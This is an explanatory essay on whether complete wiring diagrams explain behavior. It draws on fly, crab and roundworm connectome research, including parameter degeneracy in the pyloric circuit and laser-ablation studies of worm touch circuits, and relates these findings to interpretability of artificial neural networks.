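# Does a complete wiring diagram explain behavior? Lessons from connectomics for neural network interpretability

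## What a wiring diagram records, in brains and in artificial networks

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Biologists published the first one for a whole animal, a roundworm with 302 neurons, in 1986. Since 2024 they have also had maps of the adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has well over 100,000 neurons. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots, comes with a fuller map from the start, because anyone with the program can read the strength of every connection. Both fields therefore have to work out how far a complete description of a network's parts and connections explains what the network does.

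### Neurons, synapses and the making of a connectome

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) sets out the usual picture, in which a neuron receives input through branches called dendrites and sends output along another branch, the axon, often to thousands of partners. Neurons connect at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that makes the receiving cell either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current passes directly from one cell into the next.

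Light microscopes cannot resolve the finest branches of neurons, so mapmakers use electron microscopes. They cut a preserved brain into sections about a thousandth of the thickness of a hair and image each one, or they image the face of a block, shave off a layer and image the next face. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume, traces the boundaries of the cells and marks the synapses. People then proofread the result, joining fragments that the software split and separating cells that it merged. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that proofreading the map of one female fly's brain took about 33 person-years. That map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord has over 166,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete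 male fruit fly brain*.

The wiring diagram is not fully complete. Dorkenwald and colleagues attached 93.7% of the sending ends of synapses to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving ends, most of which sit on fine twigs that are hard to trace back to their cell. The missing connections are mainly weak ones. They estimate that the map contains nearly all connections of more than nine synapses, and they exclude connections with fewer than five from their analyses.

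A connectome also describes one animal. Where the fly map overlaps with an earlier partial map from another fly, the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely agree, although the mushroom body, a region involved in learning, varies a good deal. Worms may be less uniform than commonly thought. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reports that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

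### What the map leaves out

Simulating a nervous system on a computer takes more than synapse counts. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) points out that a connectome fixes the graph and the counts, while modellers choose the remaining, unmeasured quantities, often by adjusting them until the model performs its task. A simulation built this way is called a connectome-constrained model.

The most obvious omission from a wiring diagram is the strength of each connection. Simulations commonly treat strength as proportional to the number of synapses, yet Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, are somewhat more hopeful, because for some classes of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part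 of the variation in the receiving cell's response, although synapses that look alike can behave differently.

The sign of a connection, whether it excites or inhibits, depends on the transmitter and on the receptors that detect it. For the fly, a program predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images. Dorkenwald and colleagues then assume that a neuron releases only one transmitter, that acetylcholine excites, and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. The predictions are accurate in aggregate but can be wrong for a particular cell. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) found such an error when they simulated a fly connectome in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. The predicted transmitter was wrong for the APL neurons, which suppress odor-encoding cells in the living fly, so in the simulation they excited those cells through almost 23,000 synapses.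 Some neurons have no single sign to predict. For example, starburst amacrine cells in the retina release both GABA and acetylcholine, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*.

Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross the cell membrane. The mix of channels determines how readily a neuron fires and whether it fires steadily or in bursts. Jain and Lichtman list channels and the variety of receptors among the features that a purely anatomical reconstruction mostly does not show.

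Electrical synapses are missing from the fly brain map because the images lack the resolution to identify them. The worm's map includes them, though often incompletely. In the fly, a large neuron called the giant fiber triggers the escape jump, partly through electrical synapses onto a motor neuron. The connectome contains only 13 chemical synapses between the two, counting both sides of the body, or 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In a simulation by Minnick and colleagues, the giant fiber's signal did not make the motor neuron fire until the researchers added by hand, on each side, a connection equivalent to 104 synapses to represent the missing electrical ones.

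Other signals do not follow the wiring. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, and small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, can drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) describes this signalling as taking place mostly outside the synaptic connectome. These signals can change which connections matter at a given moment without visibly changing the structure, so one anatomy contains what Randi and colleagues call "a menu of possible latent circuits".

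A wiring diagram also lacks ongoing activity, because it is made from dead tissue. Neurons in a living brain fire even without a stimulus, and inhibition works by lowering that firing. The network of Minnick and colleagues starts out silent. When they drove three groups of neurons in the central complex, a region involved in steering, nothing elsewhere responded. Between 71 and 100% of the groups' synapses onto other regions came from inhibitory cells, which had no activity to reduce. Some newer projects try to add the missing activity data. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, has described a wiring diagram of a larval zebrafish brain, about 140,000 neurons, with activity recordings matched to individual cells.

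These gaps may not be permanent. Kording and colleagues propose labeling molecules in the tissue as well as imaging its shape, and training a model to infer strengths and conductances from the images. Training the model would require large-scale measurements of structure and activity from the same tissue, and they say such data do not yet exist.

### Weights, activations and circuits

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, also called neurons, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

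*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to later units. A common choice of *f* returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. A positive weight roughly corresponds to an excitatory connection, and a negative weight to an inhibitory one. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs are good enough. The weights and biases normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

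The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it runs. In a brain, the parameters include synapse strengths, ion-channel densities and the time constants for how fast cells respond. A connectome gives few of these directly. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe that it shows only which weights are nonzero.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an artificial network's behavior by the computations of its internal parts. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this to reverse engineering. A compiler turns readable source code into a binary file that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Network parameters are like that file, except that nobody wrote a readable version first. Researchers look for circuits, which are subsets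 of a network's parts and connections that they hold responsible for a given behavior. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that studying connections can reveal meaningful algorithms in the weights. For example, Voss and colleagues examined the weights into a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found that they make it respond, broadly, to windows above wheels.

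*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists six advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise, and the neurons stay the same between experiments. Both the connections and their weights are available. Many image networks reuse one set of weights across the whole picture, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study: about 1,000 for early vision in InceptionV1, against some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can start from random noise and optimize an image until it strongly excites a chosen neuron, which helps to separate what causes the neuron to respond from what merely tends to occur with the cause. They can also intervene easily, for example by ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its output with a neutral value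 to see what changes. Finally, laboratories anywhere can study the identical network, whereas every animal has a different brain and a limited lifespan.

The saving from reused weights depends on the network's design, and everything on the list requires access to the parameters, which many companies keep private for their strongest models. Within those limits, the contrast with brains makes artificial networks a useful test. If a connectome fails to account for an animal's behavior, unmeasured physiology could always be the reason, but missing measurements cannot be the reason when researchers have every weight of an artificial network and still cannot account for its behavior. According to Voss and colleagues, every weight and activation is easy to observe, but it is hard to work out what the values represent.

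### Degeneracy

Degeneracy is a further difficulty in both kinds of network. In an influential 2001 paper, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The standard example is the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter codons for 20 amino acids, so several codons can stand for the same amino acid. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) mentions serine, which UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all encode.

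Redundancy, in the engineer's sense, means having spare copies of the same part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates how this differs from degeneracy with a boat that has two engines, which is redundant, and a boat that has sails and oars, which is degenerate because either can move it but by different means. The distinction matters to anyone who explains a system by removing parts. Removing one of two identical engines doesn't change the explanation of how the boat moves, but a boat that loses its sails may still arrive because the oars now move it. Sails and oars also overlap only in part, since only oars work in a calm, and a test in steady wind could miss that difference.

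Degeneracy can hold between parts of one system, as in the boat, or between whole systems. Neuroscientists usually illustrate the second kind with the pyloric rhythm, a motor pattern in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Networks with quite different ion channel and synapse properties can produce this rhythm.

### Three questions, and four meanings of "explain"

Notation helps separate questions that discussions of connectomes often conflate. Behavior is some function *F*(*W*, *θ*, *x*), where *W* is the wiring, *θ* is all the other parameters and *x* is the input.

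A connectome determines an animal's behavior if the behavior would be the same for every value that the animal's unmeasured properties could plausibly have. If the behavior varies with those properties, the connectome alone doesn't determine it. A trained artificial network has no such unmeasured properties, because its architecture and parameters together determine the output for each input, apart from any randomness its operators add deliberately.

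The reverse question is whether behavior determines the mechanism. Where degeneracy holds, two systems, (*W*, *θ*) and (*W*′, *θ*′), can behave alike on every input anyone has tried and still work differently. Kording and colleagues describe much of neuroscience as an inverse problem of this sort, in which many parameter settings fit the same recorded activity and more data alone does not show which is correct. Such problems lack identifiability, the property that the evidence and criteria in use determine exactly one answer.

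Does a complete description explain? Someone could know *W* and *θ* exactly and still be looking at billions of numbers.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. An abacus and a pocket calculator can solve the same sum with different algorithms and different physical parts. A connectome and a file of weights both belong to the implementation level, so an account of the other two levels might be missing. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly argues that neuroscientists understand complex neural systems best by considering behavior,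 wiring, and the codes of populations and single neurons together.

Whether a description explains a system also depends on what one wants from an explanation. It may be enough to reproduce the system's activity in a computer simulation. A stricter demand is to predict new cases, such as the effect of a lesion or of a situation not used to build the model. A simulation can fail to do this. Kording and colleagues warn that parameters fitted to make a model perform one task may need to be fitted again for another. An engineer or a doctor may care most about being able to change behavior in a chosen direction. Others may want an account short enough for a person to remember and use.

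Jain and Lichtman propose to judge understanding of a neural circuit by whether one can simulate its activity, predict the effect of perturbing it, and generate realistic artificial connectomes. They argue that evolution has filled nervous systems with accidents and improvised fixes, so a simple model is hard to work out by hand. Their standard may well be right for brains, but it gives odd results for artificial networks. Anyone with the weights of a language model can simulate it perfectly by running it, and can find the effect of any ablation by carrying it out. Developers also routinely change what a model does by training it further, without knowing which internal parts have changed. By contrast, the account of the car neuron as "windows above wheels" is short and a person can reason with it, but nobody could recover the neuron's exact activations from it.

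## Crab and lobster neurons: many parameter settings, one rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Part of it, the pyloric circuit, moves the pylorus, the passage from the stomach to the hindgut. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, this circuit has only 13 neurons (Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*). The circuit keeps producing its rhythm after researchers remove the ganglion and place it in a dish of saline, so they can record from it for hours and change its surroundings.

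### A circuit with known wiring

The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and has three phases. First, the two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire a burst, a rapid series of electrical pulses called spikes. The single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires next, followed by a group of pyloric (PY) neurons. Electrical synapses connect the PD neurons to the anterior burster (AB) neuron, and these three cells form a pacemaker that bursts on its own.

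All the chemical synapses in the circuit are inhibitory. The pacemaker silences LP and PY, which then rebound and fire as the inhibition wears off. LP recovers first because most of its inhibition comes through a fast synapse from AB, while PY receives more through a slow synapse from PD. LP also inhibits the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibit each other.

Researchers can find the same named neurons in every animal, know the connections (*W* in the previous section's notation), and can easily measure the output (*F*). They can therefore ask how much the other parameters *θ* matter.

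Selverston (1980), in *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, doubted that the techniques of the day would ever yield a complete understanding of any but the simplest of the networks that produce rhythmic movements such as this one. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers could not identify and characterize all the neurons involved, and that models had added little because the data behind them were poor and incomplete. He proposed identifying every neuron, specifying the connections, and then using the table of connections to analyze how the synapses behave and interact. Researchers have largely completed the first two steps for the pyloric circuit, but they then ran into degeneracy, a problem that better wiring data could not solve.

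### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set its neurons and synapses to get a pyloric rhythm. Their model had three cells, which represented the whole pacemaker, LP and all the PY neurons. Each cell had eight membrane conductances, each a measure of how easily current flows through one type of ion channel. Seven synapses joined the cells. The pacemaker inhibited LP and PY, each through one fast and one slow synapse, LP inhibited the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibited each other.

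The researchers took the cells from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons. They chose five pacemakers, five LP cells and six PY cells that behaved like the real neurons in isolation but differed in their conductances. Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, the unit of conductance, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. At 0 the synapse is absent, and at 100 it is strong enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage for as long as it is active. The researchers simulated every combination:

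(5 × 5 × 6 choices of cells) × (5⁴ × 6³ choices of synapse strengths) = 20,250,000 networks

They called a network "pyloric-like" if the pacemaker stopped firing before LP started, and LP both started and stopped before PY did. About 20% of the networks (4,047,375) passed this test. For a stricter test, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They called a network "pyloric" if each of the 15 features fell within two standard deviations of its mean in the lobsters. This left 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the total.

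The successful networks had little in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every value from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the pyloric networks, and it is weak in real animals too. Prinz and colleagues showed two networks whose voltage traces look nearly the same, although every conductance they plotted differs at least threefold between the two.

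In a still stricter test, the researchers picked three pyloric networks, with fast, medium and slow rhythms. For each, they collected all the other networks that came within 10% of it on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and in each group the strengths of most synapses still varied over the full range. The choice of pacemaker cell was more restricted, since it largely set the speed of the rhythm.

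Across one set of five simulated networks, each of the seven synapses kept the same strength and only the cells differed. One network produced a pyloric-like rhythm. In another, LP fired continuously while the other cells were silent. Of the remaining three, one burst irregularly, one skipped every second PY burst, and one fired LP and PY in the wrong order. In this model, a connectome would not be enough to tell whether the circuit works, even if it included the exact strength of every synapse. The wiring can't be inferred from the rhythm either, because some of the pyloric networks had synapses of strength zero, so their wiring diagrams differed.

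These simplified circuits left out two cell types and treated each neuron as a single compartment with no branches. Prinz and colleagues also tested them in only one condition. A real pyloric circuit has to work under many neuromodulators, and they acknowledged that this requirement might shrink the set of acceptable networks. A more basic objection is that a search through models shows which settings could work, but real animals might still all use much the same ones. *Models wagging the dog*, a reply by Nowotny, Szucs, Selverston and colleagues, challenged the conclusion on these lines. They compared it with their own experiments and models, and questioned whether a database of simulations is an adequate way to study how circuits are built. Measurements from living animals were needed to settle the matter.

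### Variation between animals, and why averages fail

Goaillard et al. (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, recorded the rhythm in 69 wild-caught crabs. The average cycle lasted 0.53 seconds in the fastest crab and 1.44 seconds in the slowest, but each neuron started and stopped firing at about the same fraction of the cycle in every animal. Cycle length was also steady within each crab, with a standard deviation of at most 2.6% of the mean.

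The underlying parameters were much less uniform. In the LP neurons of 15 crabs, a current that neuropeptides switch on varied almost sixfold. The standard deviation of synaptic strength was about 40% of the mean for the synapse from PD to LP and about 33% for the one from AB to LP. Earlier studies had found two- to fourfold differences between crabs in a given neuron's currents and in its messenger RNA for ion channels, which indicates how actively the cell is making each channel. Marder's 2018 conference abstract, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, gives a two- to sixfold range for many of the parameters that matter to the circuit.

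Goaillard et al. give two reasons to think that most of this variation is not measurement error. Levels of channel RNA are much more similar between the two PD neurons of a single crab than between PD neurons from different crabs. Many of the measured quantities also correlate strongly with one another, which random error would not produce. On this evidence, real pyloric circuits vary a great deal, as the simulations predicted, although nobody has measured every parameter in a single animal.

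This variation causes trouble for the common practice of measuring one conductance in one group of animals and another conductance in a second group, then building a model from the averages. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, tested averaging on simulated neurons, where they knew the right answer. They generated 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances and selected the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A model neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

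A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a cell works only if two of its parameters, *x* and *y*, multiply to 12. The cell works in an animal with values (2, 6) and in one with (6, 2). Their average is (4, 4), which multiplies to 16, so a cell with the average values does not work. Averaging more animals would not help, because the working values lie on a curve and the average of points on a curve generally lies off it.

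In the simulated neurons, only the sodium conductance and one of the potassium conductances mattered. To fire twice, a cell needs enough potassium current to reset after the first spike and enough sodium current to produce the second. If either conductance is low, it fires only once. For example, one of the one-spike cells had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimeter), while another had 50 and 100. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike cells form an L, with one arm along each axis, and their average falls in the empty space between the arms. Of another 500 neurons drawn from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired one spike per burst.

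Golowasch and colleagues point out that averaging often works, as it did for their neurons that fired several spikes per burst. But averages and standard deviations don't show when it fails. A researcher who measured sodium in some cells and potassium in others would learn only that both tend to be low. Discovering that a cell needs just one of them to be low requires measuring both in the same cell. A connectome-constrained model runs the same risk if its builders fill in the unmeasured parameters with averages from many animals.

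### Stress exposes hidden differences

If two crabs produce the same rhythm with different conductances, the difference may show only when conditions change. Temperature and acidity are good ways to test this because both alter many ion channels at once and both vary in the crab's habitat. *Cancer borealis* lives in water between 3 and 24 °C and can experience a change of 10 °C in a day.

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, changed the pH of the saline around 15 crab ganglia. They moved from the normal 7.8 to either 5.5 or 10.4 in steps of about half a unit, let the ganglion recover, and then went in the other direction. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, which surprised the researchers because even moderate acidity can weaken sodium, calcium and potassium currents by up to 60% in other animals.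 Outside that range, responses varied between animals. At pH 10.4, one ganglion still had a strong three-phase rhythm while another had slowed and was firing only weakly. Earlier temperature experiments, which Haley and colleagues summarize, gave a similar result. Rhythms were robust under moderate change but differed greatly between animals at the extremes.

Circuits can also fail in many ways. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues pooled recordings from 426 crabs, some in normal conditions and others under changes in temperature, pH or neuromodulators. They divided the recordings into almost 95,000 segments of 20 seconds and used an algorithm to place segments with similar firing patterns close together on a map. The regular rhythm accounted for 57% of the segments and occupied one continuous region. The disrupted patterns formed several separate groups. In some, LP skipped cycles or fell silent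 while PD kept bursting, and in others both neurons fired irregularly.

Haley and colleagues think the animals probably fail differently because their conductances differ. The pH experiment alone cannot confirm this, because they did not measure the conductances of the ganglia they tested.

Models can test the idea more directly, because their conductances are known. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 pyloric models that produce similar rhythms from widely different settings. Each model had 27 intrinsic conductances, which belong to the cells themselves, and 7 synaptic ones. The researchers disturbed the two sets separately by multiplying each conductance *g* in the set by a random factor:

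*g* → *g* × (1 + *δu*), where *u* is a random number between −1 and 1

*δ* sets the size of the disturbance. At *δ* = 0.1 each conductance changes by up to 10%, and at *δ* = 1 it can fall anywhere between zero and double its original value. For each *δ* they made 1,000 random changes to each model and counted how often the rhythm persisted. The models tolerated different amounts of disturbance, even though their undisturbed rhythms were alike. This supports the explanation of the crab experiments, at least in principle.

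All 100 models also tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their intrinsic conductances, which depend on ion channels that a connectome mostly omits. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers changed 27 intrinsic conductances but only 7 synapses. The circuit also has a built-in pacemaker, and a network without one may depend more on its synapses.

### Most settings still fail

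Although many parameter settings can produce the same rhythm, the parameters still matter. In the simulations of Prinz and colleagues, nearly 98% of the networks failed the stricter test, even though the researchers had selected the cells for suitable behavior in advance. Out of almost 1.7 million model neurons, only nine met all the criteria for a pacemaker, 31 qualified as LP cells and 57 as PY cells. The exact percentages depend on the values that the researchers chose to sample, but working circuits are clearly a small minority.

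Goaillard et al. note that a parameter can vary between healthy animals for two reasons. It may be unimportant, so that the rhythm stays the same whatever its value, or it may be important while other parameters change to compensate. In the second case, a parameter can take different values as long as the others match it, as in the toy example, where *x* can be 2 or 6, but *y* has to be 6 if *x* is 2.

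The crabs showed signs of compensation. When the synapse from AB to LP was strong, the synapse from PD to LP tended to be weak, so the total inhibition of LP varied less than either part. Crabs with a strong PD synapse also tended to have a large neuropeptide-activated current in LP. The PD synapse delays LP's firing, while the current should make LP more excitable and advance its firing, so the two may partly offset each other. The researchers interpreted these correlations cautiously, because two parameters can correlate when the cell makes both channels through a shared process, even if the rhythm doesn't depend on the correlation.

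Varying every conductance independently would reveal the structure of the whole set of solutions. Prinz and colleagues could vary the synapses freely, but they had only 16 ready-made cells. A model with all 24 membrane conductances and 7 synaptic ones has 31 parameters, and trying just two values of each would take more than two billion simulations. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) instead ran simulations with random parameters and trained an artificial neural network to work backward from the features of a rhythm to the parameters that could have produced it. The network outputs a probability distribution over all 31 parameters, with high values only for settings that fit the data.

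They applied the method to 18 features of a recording from one crab. As in the earlier work, many of the conductances could take almost any value in the range they considered. But when the researchers drew each conductance separately from its own plausible values, the resulting circuit rarely produced the rhythm. Similarly, in the toy example, 2 and 6 are both acceptable values for *x* and for *y*, but (2, 2) gives 4 and (6, 6) gives 36.

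Next they took a working circuit, held 29 of its parameters fixed, and asked which values of the other two would preserve the rhythm. Only a narrow band of values worked, and within it the two parameters often had to rise together or move in opposite directions. They repeated this for 500 working circuits and found that the same pairs tended to compensate for each other in the same way. The strongest relationships were between conductances of the same neuron, and some match experiments. In all three model cells, for instance, a larger I<sub>A</sub>, a fast potassium current, went with a larger I<sub>H</sub>, a current activated by inhibition. In living PD and LP neurons, I<sub>H</sub> also increases when researchers make the cell produce more of the I<sub>A</sub> channel.

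Gonçalves and colleagues found a continuous path between two working circuits with very different parameters, and the rhythm hardly changed along it. In the toy example, one can similarly go from (2, 6) to (6, 2) through (3, 4) and (4, 3) while keeping the product at 12. When the researchers moved off the path in the worst direction according to their distribution, the rhythm quickly broke down. A circuit can therefore tolerate large parameter changes in some directions but be fragile in others. One path does not prove that all solutions are connected, and the researchers acknowledge that a method like theirs could miss a separate group of solutions.

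### How a neuron can find a working setting

If working settings are rare and depend on combinations of parameters, a crab needs a way to reach one and stay there while its cells constantly replace their ion channels. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues suggested that animals regulate the network's performance, and asked whether rules acting on single neurons could be enough to do this.

Real ganglia recover well from disruption. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, review experiments in which researchers cut off the ganglion's input from the rest of the nervous system. The rhythm stops, then returns over several days with the neurons firing in the right order, though often with different conductances. A single animal can thus move from one set of conductances that produces the rhythm to another. In this process,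 called homeostatic regulation, the neurons appear to sense their own activity through the calcium that enters when they fire, and they adjust their ion channels when activity is too high or too low.

It is not obvious why this should restore the order of firing. A neuron's average activity doesn't depend on when in the cycle it fires, so each cell could reach its target while the circuit produced a useless rhythm.

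Stolting and Beer studied the problem in a simple model with one unit each for PD, LP and PY and 15 parameters in total. They used an evolutionary search to find 100 different circuits with a pyloric rhythm, and then searched for regulators that could repair each circuit after a disturbance. A regulator could adjust only the excitability *θ* of the LP and PD units. In its simplest form it followed the rule

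rate of change of *θ* ∝ *B* − *ō*

where *ō* is the unit's average output and *B* is its target. A unit that is too quiet becomes more excitable, and one that is too active becomes less so. The rule contains no information about the order of firing.

For 71 of the 100 circuits, the search found a regulator that restored the rhythm after every disturbance tested. For 26, it found regulators that worked after some disturbances but not others, and for 3 it found none that worked. Some regulators disrupted circuits that had been working properly.

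A regulator that adjusts *θ* for two units can move the circuit only within a limited region of parameter space. In some circuits, a certain pair of average activities for LP and PD occurs in that region only when the firing order is correct. A regulator that targets those averages therefore restores the order when it reaches them. Stolting and Beer found that such a pair exists for 80 of their circuits, including some for which the search had not found a fully successful regulator. In 14 others, every pair of averages that occurs with the correct rhythm also occurs with a faulty one, so the outcome depends on where the disturbance leaves the circuit. In one circuit, even partial success was impossible because making LP more excitable lowered its average activity, so the regulator's corrections drove that average further from its target.

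So local rules can be enough for some circuits but not others. The model is far simpler than a real ganglion, where regulation acts on many conductances and on synapses, and the proportions would probably differ there. If the principle holds in animals, two crabs with the same healthy rhythm could differ in whether they recover from the same injury, depending on their parameters before it.

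## The worm: what forty years with a complete map did and did not explain

The pyloric circuit is a small part of a crab's nervous system, but biologists have had a map of the entire nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. In the forty years since, they have been able to test what this connectome explains by killing chosen neurons and watching how the worm behaves.

### Mapping 302 neurons

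The project began with Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, who turned to the nervous system in the early 1960s. According to Emmons (2015) in *The beginning of connectomics*, Brenner wanted an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behavior, and a nervous system small enough to describe completely. *C. elegans* is transparent, is a millimeter long, and has about 1,000 cells. Brenner reasoned that a complete wiring diagram would let researchers study how genes specify the wiring separately from how the wiring produces behavior. He planned to find mutants that behaved oddly and see what had changed in their nervous systems.

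White, Southgate and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They traced each nerve fiber by hand through printed electron microscope images, marking it with colored pens. They had tried to use a computer, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task. The work took 15 years and about 8,000 prints. The map had 302 neurons in 118 classes, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, through which neurons drive muscles.

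No series of sections covered a whole animal, so the map combines sections from three hermaphrodites and, for part of the rear, one male. According to Emmons, later work with fluorescent labels revealed only one error in how the neurons had been traced. The list of connections was less reliable. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) judged the published wiring diagrams "neither accurate nor complete and self-consistent" and assembled a corrected version from the original material and new images.

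White and colleagues hoped that the map would help biologists interpret behavioral mutants. They also warned that it would not exactly match the connections that function in a living worm, because some peptide transmitters act at a distance and leave no visible synapse. Brenner was bolder. According to Emmons, he liked to tell skeptics, "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!" when they suggested that an undiscovered connection might explain a result.

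### Behavior that the map explained

A worm backs away if an experimenter strokes it near the head with an eyebrow hair, and moves forward if the stroke is near the tail. The reconstructions suggested which cells might detect the touch, because a few neurons run just under the skin and contain unusually large microtubules, the rods that stiffen a cell. *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues, 1985) traced the connections from these cells to the muscles. The circuit has six touch receptors, 69 motor neurons, and five pairs of interneurons, which relay signals between other neurons.

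Researchers tested the proposed circuit by using a laser to kill the cells that would have become particular neurons, then observing how the worms behaved. They found that signals from the front of the body travel through two types of interneuron, AVD and AVB, and signals from the rear through a third, PVC. The receptors in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement and those in the head to the circuit for backward movement, as the worms' behavior would suggest. The touch receptors also synapse onto many cells that probably have no part in the movement, so researchers could propose a circuit from the map but needed the laser experiments to learn which parts of it the response required.

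Some mutants fitted Brenner's plan too. Worms with a defective *unc-4* gene swim forward normally but curl up instead of reversing when touched on the head. Emmons recounts that White found the cause in the wiring. The motor neurons on the worm's underside that drive backward movement were receiving input from the neurons that command forward movement.

Predicting what an unstudied neuron does is harder. The worm's wiring is so dense that removing any one class of neuron still leaves a path from the touch receptors to every muscle. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, therefore used control theory, which studies whether a set of inputs can steer a system into any chosen state. They approximated the nervous system, near rest, by linear equations:

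rate of change of *x* = *Ax* + *Bu*, with *y* = *Cx*

Here *x* is the activity of every neuron and muscle, *A* is the wiring, *u* is the set of signals arriving at the touch receptors, and *y* is the state of the muscles. *B* picks out the receptors and *C* picks out the muscles. The question was how many muscles the signals could control independently of one another.

Suppose one neuron drives two muscles, the second twice as strongly as the first. Any signal from the neuron changes the second muscle twice as much as the first, so it cannot contract one without the other. Adding a second neuron that independently drives one of the muscles allows them to be controlled separately. A neuron can therefore matter for control even if every muscle stays connected after that neuron dies.

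In Yan and colleagues' model of the intact worm, 89 of the 95 muscles were independently controllable. The researchers deleted each of 103 neuron classes from the model in turn, and nine of the deletions lowered that number. Earlier experiments had already linked eight of the nine classes to movement. The ninth was PDB, a single motor neuron with no known role. When the researchers killed PDB in living worms, 63.8% of deep turns were toward the belly, compared with 81.9% in worms that went through the same procedure without losing the cell.

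They also predicted that losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 alone would impair movement, while losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 alone would not. Biologists had thought these six motor neurons, the DD class, were wired in much the same way. In the experiments, killing DD04 or DD05 changed how the rear of the body moved, and killing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect.

These predictions came from wiring alone, and they held up when the researchers deleted or rewired some of the connections to imitate errors in the map. But they cover only which neurons are needed for full control of the muscles. The analysis identified PDB as one of these neurons, but it took the experiment to show that losing PDB weakens the worm's preference for turning toward the belly. Yan and colleagues say that finding out how to control the muscles would require including the nonlinear behavior that their equations leave out.

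### Signals that the anatomy did not predict

So the map did explain some behavior, though critics of connectomics sometimes say it explained none. Their criticism is stronger for the nerve ring, a dense band of fibers around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. Circuits there and in nearby clusters of neurons control most of what a worm does, including finding food and avoiding danger. Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent in this part of the diagram. The neurons are so heavily interconnected that each is linked to nearly every other in a few steps.

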